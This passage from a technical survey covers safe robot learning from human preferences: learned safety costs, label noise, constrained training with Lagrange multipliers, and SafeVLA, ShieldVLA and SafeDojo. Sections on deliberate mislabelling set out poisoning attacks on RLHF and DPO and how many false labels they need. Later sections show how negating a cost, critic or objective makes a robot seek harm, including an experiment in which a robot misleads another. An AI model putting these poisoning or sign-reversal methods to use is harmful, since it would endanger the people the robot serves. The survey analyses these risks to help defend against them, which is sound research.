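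On balanced test data, a cost model trained on all three rounds misjudged the safety of about one answer in seven. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee about how likely the finished model is to meet the cost limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applies the same combination of comparisons and safety labels to control problems. Each safety label covers a whole trajectory, and training fits a per-step cost whose total stays within the limit on safe trajectories and exceeds it on unsafe ones.

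### Raters with different aims

Preference data often includes no separate safety judgments. A company might have thousands of comparisons from customers who wanted different things from their robots but all disliked collisions. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied how to extract this shared dislike. They modelled each rater's reward as a personal part plus a common part, which subtracts a large penalty for every unsafe step. If a single penalty is more than twice what personal taste could contribute over a whole run, every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. They proved that, under this condition and with unlimited data, one reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will rank all safe runs above all unsafe ones. The proof does not apply if some raters would accept an unsafe step, such as a near miss, to save 4 seconds.

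A reward model learned from human ratings reflects the raters' personal tastes as well as their judgments about safety. When a robot has a new task, it has to add the model's score to the new task's reward, so the tastes carry over too. The designer also has to choose a weight for the score without knowing how much of it concerns safety.

Lin and Brown instead learn skills from the comparisons and reuse them in new tasks. One network infers a short code from each rater's comparisons to represent what that person wanted. A low-level policy learns to behave as a person with a given code would like. For a new task, a high-level policy picks a code at every step and is trained on that task's reward alone. The high-level policy never chooses the robot's movements directly, so it can only combine behaviours that some rater would have approved.

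They tested this in six simulated environments where robots had to reach goals or run at certain speeds while avoiding forbidden areas or obeying speed limits. The labels came from known reward functions, not human raters. In the table, a task reward of 1 matches a method that was given the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 matches a robot trained on the task reward alone. The last two rows are versions of the new method that learn the skills in different ways.

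| Source of safety information | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| True safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Mixed comparisons, one reward model with weight 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Mixed comparisons, skills (Safe-VPL) | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Mixed comparisons, skills (Safe-CPL) | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On average, comparisons about safety only, collected as in Safe RLHF, worked practically as well as the true rule, and learning skills from mixed comparisons came close. On one navigation task, however, Safe-VPL had a cost of 0.166, worse than the single reward model's 0.101. In a toy language problem where the model chose between two answers, training on the task reward alone produced a safety cost of 0.24. The skill method reduced that cost to zero but lowered the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

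The design also limits what a reversed task reward could do. Lin and Brown proved that if every skill is optimal for its code, any combination of skills is safe, whatever reward is used to select them, including a negated task reward. This protection does not help if the comparisons that shaped the skills were wrong.

### Corrections and failed attempts

Corrections can also be read as comparisons. Feldman and colleagues list several ways people have corrected robots in earlier studies, such as steering the robot back to safety, indicating a direction or physically tracing the boundary of the safe area. However, people sometimes correct a robot for reasons other than danger, and their corrections are not always good.

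*Q-OIL* (2026) measured both problems. Eight people with experience teleoperating robots supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, and took over whenever they saw fit. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's, judged by the success expected to follow, in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A learner that treated every correction as better than the robot's action would therefore have been wrong 30% to 48% of the time. If it also treated every takeover as a sign of danger, it would have learned to treat a lack of progress as dangerous. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections only as soft guidance.

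Failed demonstrations are a more direct source of safety labels, but it may not be clear which part of the run was at fault. Suppose someone steers the kitchen robot safely for nine seconds and then bumps into a chair. Labelling the whole run unsafe would condemn nine seconds of good driving. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, proposed a way round this for robotic wheelchairs, whose users can be expected to fail often while learning. Their algorithm looks for a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In simplified form it solves

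$$\min_{h,\ \xi\ge 0}\ \|h\|+w\sum_j \xi_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_i)\ge r_{\text{safe}},\qquad h(x_j)\le r_{\text{fail}}+\xi_j$$

where the x_i are states from successful runs, the x_j are states from failed ones, r_safe is positive and r_fail is negative. The slack ξ_j allows h to ignore a failure label at a price set by w. Paying that price is worthwhile where successful runs passed through the same state, as they would have in the first nine seconds. Where only failed runs went, h can stay negative for free. In a preliminary simulation of a point moving past a round obstacle, the unsafe region matched the obstacle although nobody had marked its position. The method also rated a harmless area as less safe because too few successful runs had crossed it.

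Newer methods use neural networks for the same problem. *TraCeS* (2025) estimates how much each step contributed to a violation from labels on whole trajectories. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost by comparing groups of runs that people rejected with a larger unlabelled collection, then trains the robot to copy the unlabelled runs with low estimated cost. *OSIL* (2026) learns a similar cost but uses it for the constraint in a CMDP. *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* both treat whatever the rejected runs have in common as dangerous, so if people rejected runs for being clumsy, the robot learns a rule against clumsiness.

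### Random mistakes and a complete swap

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how wrong labels affect a learned score. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the long route, and a random share ε of all labels is then swapped. The share of labels that favour the long route becomes

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

and the learned difference between the scores becomes log(p′/(1 − p′)). For ε below one half, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p. With plenty of labels and a flexible enough network, a random minority of mistakes therefore shrinks the difference but cannot change its sign.

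| Labels swapped at random | Labels favouring the long route | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

Label errors that weaken a learned safety score can still lead a robot to act unsafely. Suppose the kitchen robot multiplies the learned difference by a fixed weight of 2.5 and uses the result as a penalty on the short route. With the original labels the penalty is 5.5, more than the 4 points that the shortcut saves. With 20% of the labels swapped, the penalty is only 2.6, and the robot takes the shortcut. A cost model that forbids any route with a cost above zero would be more robust. If nine in ten raters call the short route unsafe, its cost is 2.2, and 20% random errors reduce this to 1.05, so the route is still forbidden. Either design can still fail on rare hazards, because few labels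 cover them. If three people label a hazard and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 22% of cases.

Swapping every label does something else. The loss becomes

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(R(B_i)-R(A_i)\big)$$

which is the original loss with −R in place of R. Whatever score fitted the original labels best, its negative now fits the swapped ones equally well. The safety labels in Dai and colleagues' cost model work the same way, since changing the sign of s changes the sign of C. The rule that cost must not exceed zero then permits exactly the runs that raters called unsafe. A limit, which is so useful against a change of scale, gives no protection against a change of sign. A robot under a reversed limit need only be unsafe enough to meet it, while one with a reversed penalty would look for the most dangerous run it could find.

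Changing one sign in the training program has the same effect as relabeling the data. Dai and colleagues warned that a bad actor could use their published data to train a language model with reversed objectives. A robot that learns only from recorded data may stop short of harm when trained on a negated reward, because its training method rates unfamiliar actions pessimistically.

Experiments with random errors fit the formula reasonably well. When Lin and Brown flipped labels at random, safety got worse while task reward hardly changed, so someone monitoring only task reward would have missed the problem.

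Robust training can recover much of the performance lost to random labelling errors. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) adjusted the policies of simulated robot arms with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy to make the preferred runs more probable, without a reward model. Its method accepts a policy that agrees with enough of the comparisons between runs, based on an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If a policy had to agree with every comparison, a single false label could rule out the right one. In one task the arm had to pass obstacles on the left, which the original policy did in about 20% of runs. The table gives the percentage after training for this method and three others.

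| Method | Correct labels | 20% inverted | 30% inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| CPO | 69 | 70 | 71 |
| IPO | 63 | 47 | 58 |
| SimPO | 43 | 9 | 21 |

CPO was also unaffected by the errors, though it had learned less to begin with. Vatsa and colleagues suggest that a built-in tendency to copy the preferred runs limited its learning. RoDiF's advantage was smaller on harder tasks. In block stacking, the share of runs in the preferred order fell from 52% with correct labels to 41% with 30% of labels inverted, compared with 26% before training. For the obstacle task, the researchers set the estimate of wrong labels knowing the true share, which a user would have to guess. The preferences concerned styles of movement, so the results show that a robot can learn a preference from noisy labels, but the experiments did not test whether it avoids harm.

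Another remedy is to combine noisy comparisons with a few expert demonstrations, as *TREND* (2025) does. On a simulated drawer-opening task with labels from a vision-language model, this raised the success rate by more than 40%.

### Mistakes that raters share

All these remedies rely on most labels being right. If the raters make the same mistake, their false labels agree, and collecting more of them makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. For example, if everybody rates the kitchen robot from a camera angle that makes the pot look further from the person than it is, their labels will be reversed for close passes and correct for everything else. By the argument above, the learned score will also be reversed for close passes, and a filter that looks for disagreement will not detect the error.

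*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) gives a hint that real labels can go wrong in this way. In two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, people's choices contradicted the task's official reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. The paper treats this as noise, but raters choosing at random would contradict the reward only about half the time, so carelessness alone probably does not explain the 60%. The raters may have been judging something the official reward does not measure, in which case it is unclear whether the raters or the reward was wrong. When the researchers added artificial errors to labels for a simulated four-legged robot, every method they tested got worse as the error rate neared 50%.

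A related problem arises when one group of raters supplies most of the data. Lin and Brown proved that, above a certain share, the learned ranking of runs becomes the same as that group's. With ten possible runs, a share of more than 90% is always enough, and a smaller share may be. In their experiments, raters with one goal contributed ten times as much data as the others. With a single reward model, performance averaged over the weights they tried then fell by at least 0.1 on the scale of the earlier table. When the reward model had a high weight, the robot was safe on every task but did well only on those that suited the majority. The skill method's performance changed by less than 0.02. The skill method therefore helps against a majority with unusual goals, but the raters in these experiments all had the same correct idea of safety, and a shared wrong idea would have carried over to every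 skill.

### Deliberate mislabelling

Someone who falsifies labels on purpose can reverse a learned preference with fewer false labels than random errors would require. In the kitchen example, random swaps have to affect over half of the labels to reverse the preference for the long route. If 90 out of 100 labels favour that route, a person choosing which labels to falsify needs to reverse only 41 of those 90. The comparisons that bear on a particular hazard may be a tiny part of the dataset, so enough of them could be false to reverse the preference even when the overall error rate is 1%.

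Recent theory asks how many false labels it takes to change a whole policy. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who knows everything about the learner and adds false comparisons to n genuine ones. They assumed a simplified learner whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For RLHF that keeps the policy close to an original one, they proved that the attacker never needs more than about

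$$\frac{1}{0.28}\left(\rho\,\|\omega\|^{2}+\frac{2n\,\|\omega\|}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\right)$$

added comparisons. Here ω is a set of feature weights that makes the attacker's chosen policy the best one, ρ is the strength of a term in the training loss that keeps the weights small, and γ is the discount factor. The number grows in proportion to the genuine data, which looks reassuring. But it is a number that is always sufficient, and an attacker may need far fewer. They also proved a minimum for DPO, but it falls as genuine data accumulate and eventually says nothing. Neither result proves that a large honest dataset protects a robot.

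Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, found a more informative minimum for an attacker who can only swap existing labels. For DPO with a similarly simplified policy, the number of swaps must be at least

$$\frac{\|g\|-\epsilon}{2b}$$

where g measures how strongly the genuine comparisons pull training away from the attacker's policy, ϵ is how much of that pull may remain, and b controls how strongly training responds to each comparison. The reason is that one swap can cancel at most 2b of the pull. If the pull is 50, b is 0.1 and none of the pull may remain, the attacker needs at least 250 swaps. The pull is a sum over the dataset, so twice as many comparisons of the same kind roughly double the minimum. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee success, since for some policies no set of swaps will work.

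Trying to prevent rare disasters makes a learner more sensitive to false labels. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied a learner that maximises its average reward over the worst share α of its runs. An error that affects those runs can count up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average, or 20 times as much if α is 5%. Their upper bound on the total loss from false labels grows in proportion to the number of labels flipped and to 1/α. They reduce the damage by giving less weight to comparisons the learner is still very uncertain about, where a false label does the most harm. In small abstract problems, this lowered the loss under four kinds of attack. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of theory to several learners at once when a fixed fraction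 of the recorded data is false.

A defence can limit the harm from false labels without identifying them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate in advance how much each comparison would shift training if somebody had swapped its label. If up to K labels may be false, they discard the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, or give them less weight. They proved limits on the two remaining sources of error, which are the information lost with the discarded comparisons and the effect of any false labels among the rest. However, the simplest form of their combined limit is no lower than the most that K swaps could do to an undefended learner, so the defence helps only when the remaining comparisons carry much the same information as the discarded ones. In their tests on three collections of text preferences,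 discarding worked best when the false labels were concentrated among the most influential comparisons.

That condition could be hard to meet for a robot. Comparisons between the most dissimilar runs have the largest potential effect, and these may include the clearest contrasts between a safe run and a crash.

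## Training a robot under a learned safety cost

A learned cost only scores behaviour, so the robot's safety also depends on how training weighs that score against the task reward. A robot trained with a perfectly accurate cost can still behave dangerously, as in the hot pot example.

### The weakness of a fixed penalty

The simplest method is a fixed penalty. A penalty of 10 was enough to send the kitchen robot the long way around the person. Suppose its owner wants faster service, so an engineer multiplies the task reward by 3 and retrains the robot. The short route now scores −30 − 10 = −40 and the long one −42, so the robot carries boiling water past the person, even though the engineer did not change the safety term.

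If k is the number by which the engineer multiplies the task reward, the robot prefers the short route when

$$-10k-10>-14k,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k>\frac{10}{4}=2.5$$

The 10 is the penalty and the 4 is the number of seconds that the shortcut saves.

| Task reward multiplied by | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice | Penalty needed to keep it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −14 | Long | More than 4 |
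| 2 | −30 | −28 | Long | More than 8 |
| 2.5 | −35 | −35 | Either | More than 10 |
| 3 | −40 | −42 | Short | More than 12 |

A constraint that the cost must be 0 would keep the robot away from the person whatever the value of k. OpenAI made a similar argument when it released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated test tasks, in 2019. If a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, collisions become worth the fine when the pay is high enough. An enormous penalty is not a good solution either, because a robot that is penalized heavily for every early mistake may learn to do nothing.

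### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to train under a constraint is to let the penalty change during training. Write J_R for the policy's expected reward, J_C for its expected cost and d for the limit. The Lagrangian method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ by the rule

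$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

where α sets the speed of adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation.

Suppose the kitchen robot may pass close to the person in one run out of ten, so that d = 0.1. Let α be 0.5, and let λ start at 10 after the engineer has tripled the reward. The robot takes the short route, and each update adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 to λ. After five updates λ is above 12 and the robot switches to the long route. Each update then subtracts 0.05 until λ falls below 12 and the robot takes the short route again. It then repeats a cycle of one short trip and nine long ones, with an average cost of exactly 0.1.

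In this simplified case, the finished robot's behaviour depends on when training stops. If λ is just below 12 then, the robot takes the short route every time. Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a multiplier that responds late and then overshoots. The standard rule for updating the multiplier uses only the accumulated excess of cost over the limit. They added one term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing.

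Later work still needs tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a low starting value for λ delays safe behaviour, a high one can prevent the robot from completing its task, and too high an α causes excessive oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation with a more elaborate controller, tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state its own multiplier. A network that generalises between states can then penalise safe places for being near a hazard, so the method needs further measures to stay stable.

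The multiplier compensates for a change in reward only while someone keeps updating it. If the engineer saves its final value of 12.4 and reuses it as a constant, the robot has a fixed penalty again, with a switching point of 12.4/4 = 3.1.

### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Lagrangian method to retrain SPOC, a VLA model that had learned household tasks by imitation. SPOC controls a simulated mobile robot with an arm and two cameras. Its tasks were to find an object in a home, pick one up, or find one and then pick it up.

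No human ratings went into the cost. Zhang and colleagues wrote five rules for the simulator, which added 1 to the cost whenever the robot

- collided or got stuck in a tight corner,
- hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see,
- disturbed fragile objects near its target,
- knocked down something precariously placed, or
- touched dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

A cost learned from people could replace these rules without any change to the algorithm, but its errors would then affect the result.

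They set the limit at 20% of the safety cost of FLaRe, which is the same model retrained for task reward alone. In the object-finding task, this limit allowed about 2.3 unsafe events per run. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average safety cost per run.

| Task | Reward only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier (SafeVLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
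| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost across the three tasks was 84% below FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. The fixed penalty lowered success on two tasks and did not improve safety on the third. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, but none that kept the cost within the limit had as high a success rate as the adjustable penalty.

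Much of the safe behaviour carried over to new conditions. Given unfamiliar instructions that made success practically impossible, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 unsafe events per run and FLaRe averaged 71.7. Changes in appearance had more effect on SafeVLA than the unfamiliar instructions did. New colours on walls and floors raised its cost from 1.9 to 3.1 for finding an object, and to 15.3 for finding and picking one up. Zhang and colleagues also counted violations in five categories that GPT-4 had proposed after training, and SafeVLA's cost was again far lower than FLaRe's. The original five rules already covered at least 95% of those violations, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The variety of training scenes mattered more. A version trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards had a cost of 5.0 for finding an object, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty.

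The limit is lenient. An average of 2.3 events per run allows two small bumps in every run, but also 230 events in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. Every event has a cost of 1, so nudging a chair counts the same as spilling boiling water. Zhang and colleagues found that SafeVLA's worst test run had about 1/35 of the cost of FLaRe's worst, which is encouraging, but the training objective doesn't require it. They suggest weighting events by severity and training on the worst runs as well as the average.

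A robot that learns by trial also causes some harm during training, because the multiplier rises only after violations have occurred. SafeVLA's average cost took about a million training steps to fall below the limit. At no more than 600 steps per run, that is at least 1,600 runs and 3,800 unsafe events. If the robot then averaged 1.9 events per run, as it did in the final test, the remaining 14 million steps added over 40,000 more, all within the limit. These events do no real damage in a simulator, but *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which accompanied Safety Gym, anticipated that training would move into the real world because simulators cannot reproduce things like human behaviour well enough. This many unsafe events would be unacceptable in real-world training.

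Zhang and colleagues say that relying on simulation is a main limitation. They ran the policy on a real two-armed robot for a pick-up task and observed that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they call for much more extensive physical tests. *VLSA* (2025) objects that SafeVLA has no mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot is running, so its safety depends on the actions the network produces.

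### A gate instead of a price

With a multiplier, reward and cost compete everywhere, even in the middle of an empty room. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, separate them by asking at each step whether the robot can still stay safe. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative once harm has occurred, such as the distance to a person minus the required clearance. The safety value of a state is

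$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^{t}\,\ell(s_t)\qquad\text{with } s_0=s$$

The minimum is the value at the worst moment of a run, so many safe seconds cannot compensate for one collision. The maximum is the value under the policy that makes this worst moment as harmless as possible. If V is negative even under that policy, the state lies in the backward reachable tube.

A network called a safety critic learns Q(s, a), the safety value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The loss that training minimises in each state is then

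$$\begin{cases}\ \mathcal L_{\text{reward}}(s) & \text{if } Q(s,\pi(s))>\delta\\[4pt] -\beta\,Q(s,\pi(s)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the safety value of the policy's action is above the threshold δ, training optimizes only the task reward. Otherwise, it adjusts the action only to raise the safety value. The weight β rises and falls with the average cost, like a Lagrange multiplier, but affects only states where the safety value is not above δ.

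The kitchen robot would receive no penalty for moving quickly on the far side of the room. If it approached the person, training would stop rewarding speed and push it away. The short route would then require a detour partway through, so the long route would be quicker. Tripling the task reward would not change the point at which training switches from rewarding speed to pushing the robot away. It could still interfere indirectly with the robot's behavior in unsafe states, because larger updates in safe states change the same network weights that produce its actions in unsafe ones.

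The safety margins in these experiments came from a vision-language model that scored each camera image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room was left to manoeuvre. People wrote the questions and chose their weights. A simple statistical fit then adjusted the scores using one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. The simulator supplied these labels, but a person watching the runs could too.

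Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA's on five simulated tasks. The table gives the success rate followed by the average cost. A run counts as a success only if the robot finishes without a violation, so SafeVLA's rates are lower here than in its own tests.

| Robot and task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car steering around obstacles | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
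| Small wheeled robot driving to a coloured ball | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
| Household robot finding an object | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
| Household robot fetching an object | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

The success rate rose by 0.13 on average. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions on the five tasks average only 47%. That is still a clear improvement, but in more than half of its runs the robot arm either fails to reach its target or does something unsafe on the way.

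On the wheeled robot, most of the gain in safety came from the critic and its labels, and the gate mainly allowed the robot to finish more often. Tayal and Nambi also used the same critic without the gate, as an ordinary penalty with an adjustable multiplier. The cost was 7.80 with the penalty and 6.90 with the gate, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA. The success rates were 33%, 54% and 34%, respectively. When the researchers replaced the image scores used as labels with a plain record of collisions, the robot's cost fell further, to 2.80, but its success rate dropped to 31%.

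ShieldVLA also performed better than SafeVLA with unfamiliar colours and lighting. When both were changed, the wheeled robot's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 with ShieldVLA and from 14.6 to 22.7 with SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the critic giving more cautious estimates for unfamiliar images, which makes the gate intervene earlier. This is hard to reconcile with their design, in which the gate operates only during training. The policy may instead have learned to keep a greater distance.

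The paper reports several limits. The experiments used only simulators, and the safety claims rest on those experiments rather than on a proof. The critic can learn where danger begins only if the robot often gets close to danger, so when unsafe events are very rare, someone has to set δ by hand. The image scores are also a weak source of safety labels. On difficult images from just before contact, the best version ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller vision-language model gave the same score to every question about an image.

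### Practising on predicted video

To prevent robots from causing harm while they learn, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would show after a given series of actions. A second network estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step. The cost of an imagined run is the average of this probability over its 16 riskiest steps, and a Lagrange multiplier holds the average cost of a group of runs to a limit of 0.2. The robot breaks nothing while it practises, but the two networks first had to learn from 1,500 recorded simulator runs for each group of four tasks, and half of those runs included collisions.

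SafeDojo scores each run relative to others that start from the same situation. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and does the same separately for cost. Tripling every reward would also triple the standard deviation, so the scores would not change. This removes the rescaling problem, but the size of the multiplier still matters. On one task, raising the multiplier's starting value from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the share of runs completed without contact from 58% to 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value.

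In simulated tasks with an obstacle close to the target, SafeDojo's arm finished without touching the obstacle in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in positions absent from training, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. The difference was larger on real robot arms, 70% compared with 36%, but each of the five tasks had only ten trials. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety cost, completed the task in 66% of the real-robot trials but did so without contact in only 22%.

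A low predicted cost does not guarantee few collisions. On the task just mentioned, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet the arm touched the obstacle in 28% of test runs. The two numbers measure different things, and the paper cautions that meeting the limit in predicted runs does not establish that the robot will meet it in use. It also notes that prediction errors build up over long runs and that its collision labels ignore how hard the contact was. It recommends runtime monitoring and human oversight.

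### Changing the objective afterwards

ShieldVLA uses its critic and gate only during training. The finished robot runs a single policy, and no runtime guard checks its actions. This makes the robot simpler and faster, but it leaves all of the caution in the policy's weights. If someone later retrains the policy for task reward alone, no term in the new objective penalizes unsafe actions, however well the original training worked. In the kitchen example, the robot would take the short route again. The same applies to SafeVLA, whose multiplier is also used only during training.

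How quickly the caution would erode depends on how further training changes a finished VLA model. Tayal and Nambi's robustness tests did not measure this, because they changed the images and left the weights alone. FLaRe gives some idea of what training for reward alone can do. Starting from the same model as SafeVLA, it raised the success rate on the find-and-pick-up task from 14% to 60.5%, but the cost also rose, from 14.0 to 43.4. The original model had no special safety training to lose, and a robot that gets more done has more chances to hit things. Even so, getting better at the task did not make the robot safer. To retrain ShieldVLA safely, a developer would need to keep the critic, restore the gate and continue training both on the new task.

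Reversing the constraint requires a more specific change, and the effect depends on the method. With a fixed penalty, changing the sign of the cost is enough. The short route then scores −10 + 10 = 0, compared with −14 for the longer route. With a multiplier and a cost that counts unsafe events, the same change reverses the constraint only temporarily. The negated cost can never exceed the limit, so the update rule lowers λ to zero. The robot earns a bonus for unsafe events while λ is falling, but by the end the constraint has eroded. To make the robot keep seeking harm, someone would also have to turn the limit into a minimum number of unsafe events.

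Negating the output of ShieldVLA's critic would reverse the gate. Training would push the robot towards danger when it was safe, and reward it for the task only once it was in danger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with SafeVLA, that somebody could in theory use their method to build unsafe intentions into a model.

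## Reversing the objective of a robot that plans its actions

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA use their costs only during training, so reversing either means training the robot again. A robot that plans uses its objective every time it acts. It predicts the outcome of several possible actions, scores each outcome and carries out the action with the highest score. A change to the scoring therefore takes effect at the robot's next decision. This is why Vanderelst and Winfield could turn a helpful robot into a misleading one by changing a single line of code.

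### Two robots and two buttons

Vanderelst and Winfield first described the experiment in 2016 and published it at a conference in 2018. It was based on an imaginary scene in which someone plays a shell game against a swindler, and a robot assistant that can see through the cups points out the right one. In the laboratory version, two marked positions in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres served as buttons, one right and one wrong. Two Naos, humanoid robots 60 cm tall, acted as player and assistant. The player walked towards a button that the researchers had selected in advance. Only the assistant had information about which button was right.

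About once a second, the assistant's software listed five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. A prediction module then worked out where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the player was heading for whichever button lay closest to its direction of movement, but would go to any button the assistant pointed at. It also assumed that the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

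Finally, an evaluation module scored each predicted outcome, once for the player and once for the assistant:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(d-0.25)}}$$

d is the robot's predicted final distance from the wrong button, in metres. A robot standing on the wrong button scores 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. At half a metre the score is 0.92, and if the buttons are 2 m apart, a robot on the right one scores almost exactly 1. The formula is therefore close to a yes-or-no test of whether the robot will end up at the wrong button. If the best action scored more than 0.2 above the worst, the assistant carried it out. Otherwise it continued what it was doing.

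### One changed line

The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed turns the two scores into a single total, Q:

$$Q=\begin{cases}q_{\text{player}} & \text{helpful robot}\\ q_{\text{assistant}} & \text{competitive robot}\\ -\,q_{\text{player}} & \text{aggressive robot}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the player is walking towards the wrong button, the buttons are 2 m apart, and the assistant stands halfway between them. Four of the five actions then have these totals:

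| Assistant's action | Player ends up at | Helpful | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Point to the right button | Right button | 1.00 | 0.999 | −1.00 |
| Walk to the right button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 1.000 | −0.08 |

The fifth action, walking to the wrong button, might help the player by blocking the path. But a player who stopped half a metre short would score only 0.92, so pointing is better.

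The helpful robot pointed to the right button, and the player changed course. The competitive robot walked to the right button without correcting the player. Under these assumptions, that action scores only slightly better than the alternatives, because the formula rewards distance from the wrong button and the robot is already a metre away from it. The aggressive robot did nothing, which was one of three actions that tied for the best total.

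When the player started towards the right button instead, the helpful robot did nothing. The competitive robot went to the same button and got in the player's way. The aggressive robot never went to the right button to win for itself, but pointed to the wrong one, and the player turned round and lost. The competitive robot's behaviour corresponds to erosion, since the player's outcome no longer counts and the player suffers only when it is in the robot's way, while the aggressive robot's behaviour is a reversal.

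Vanderelst and Winfield show only 18 runs, three for each combination of robot and starting direction. More runs would probably have looked the same, because the formula almost determines the result. A bigger limitation is that the player was programmed to follow the assistant's pointing every time, and the prediction module was built on the assumption that it would. A person who kept losing would soon stop following the advice, and the aggressive robot's predictions would then be wrong. The experiment confirms that negating the score reverses the robot's choices, but it doesn't measure how much harm such a robot could do to people who can learn to distrust it.

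### Reversing the kitchen robot

The kitchen robot can plan in the same way by comparing the two routes before it leaves the stove. Putting a minus sign in front of the whole penalised reward, with the penalty still at 10, gives

$$-(-10-10)=20\quad\text{for the short route},\qquad -(-14-0)=14\quad\text{for the long route,}$$

and the robot carries the boiling water past the person. The result depends on which part of the objective changes sign:

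| Objective | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward with penalty | −20 | −14 | Long |
| Whole penalised reward negated | 20 | 14 | Short |
| Task reward negated, penalty unchanged | 0 | 14 | Long |
| Task reward negated, cost must be 0 | Forbidden | 14 | Long |
| Cost negated, limit of 0 unchanged | −10 | −14 | Short |
| Cost must be at least 1 | −10 | Forbidden | Short |

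If the robot had more than these two options, negating the whole penalised reward would also make it dawdle, but it could dawdle close to the person.

Under a hard constraint, negating only the task reward produces a slow robot that still keeps clear of the person. Reversing this robot requires changing the constraint. As in training with a multiplier, negating the cost only makes the constraint ineffective. Both routes then satisfy the limit of 0, so the robot takes the faster one. It seeks contact only when the constraint requires a cost of at least 1.

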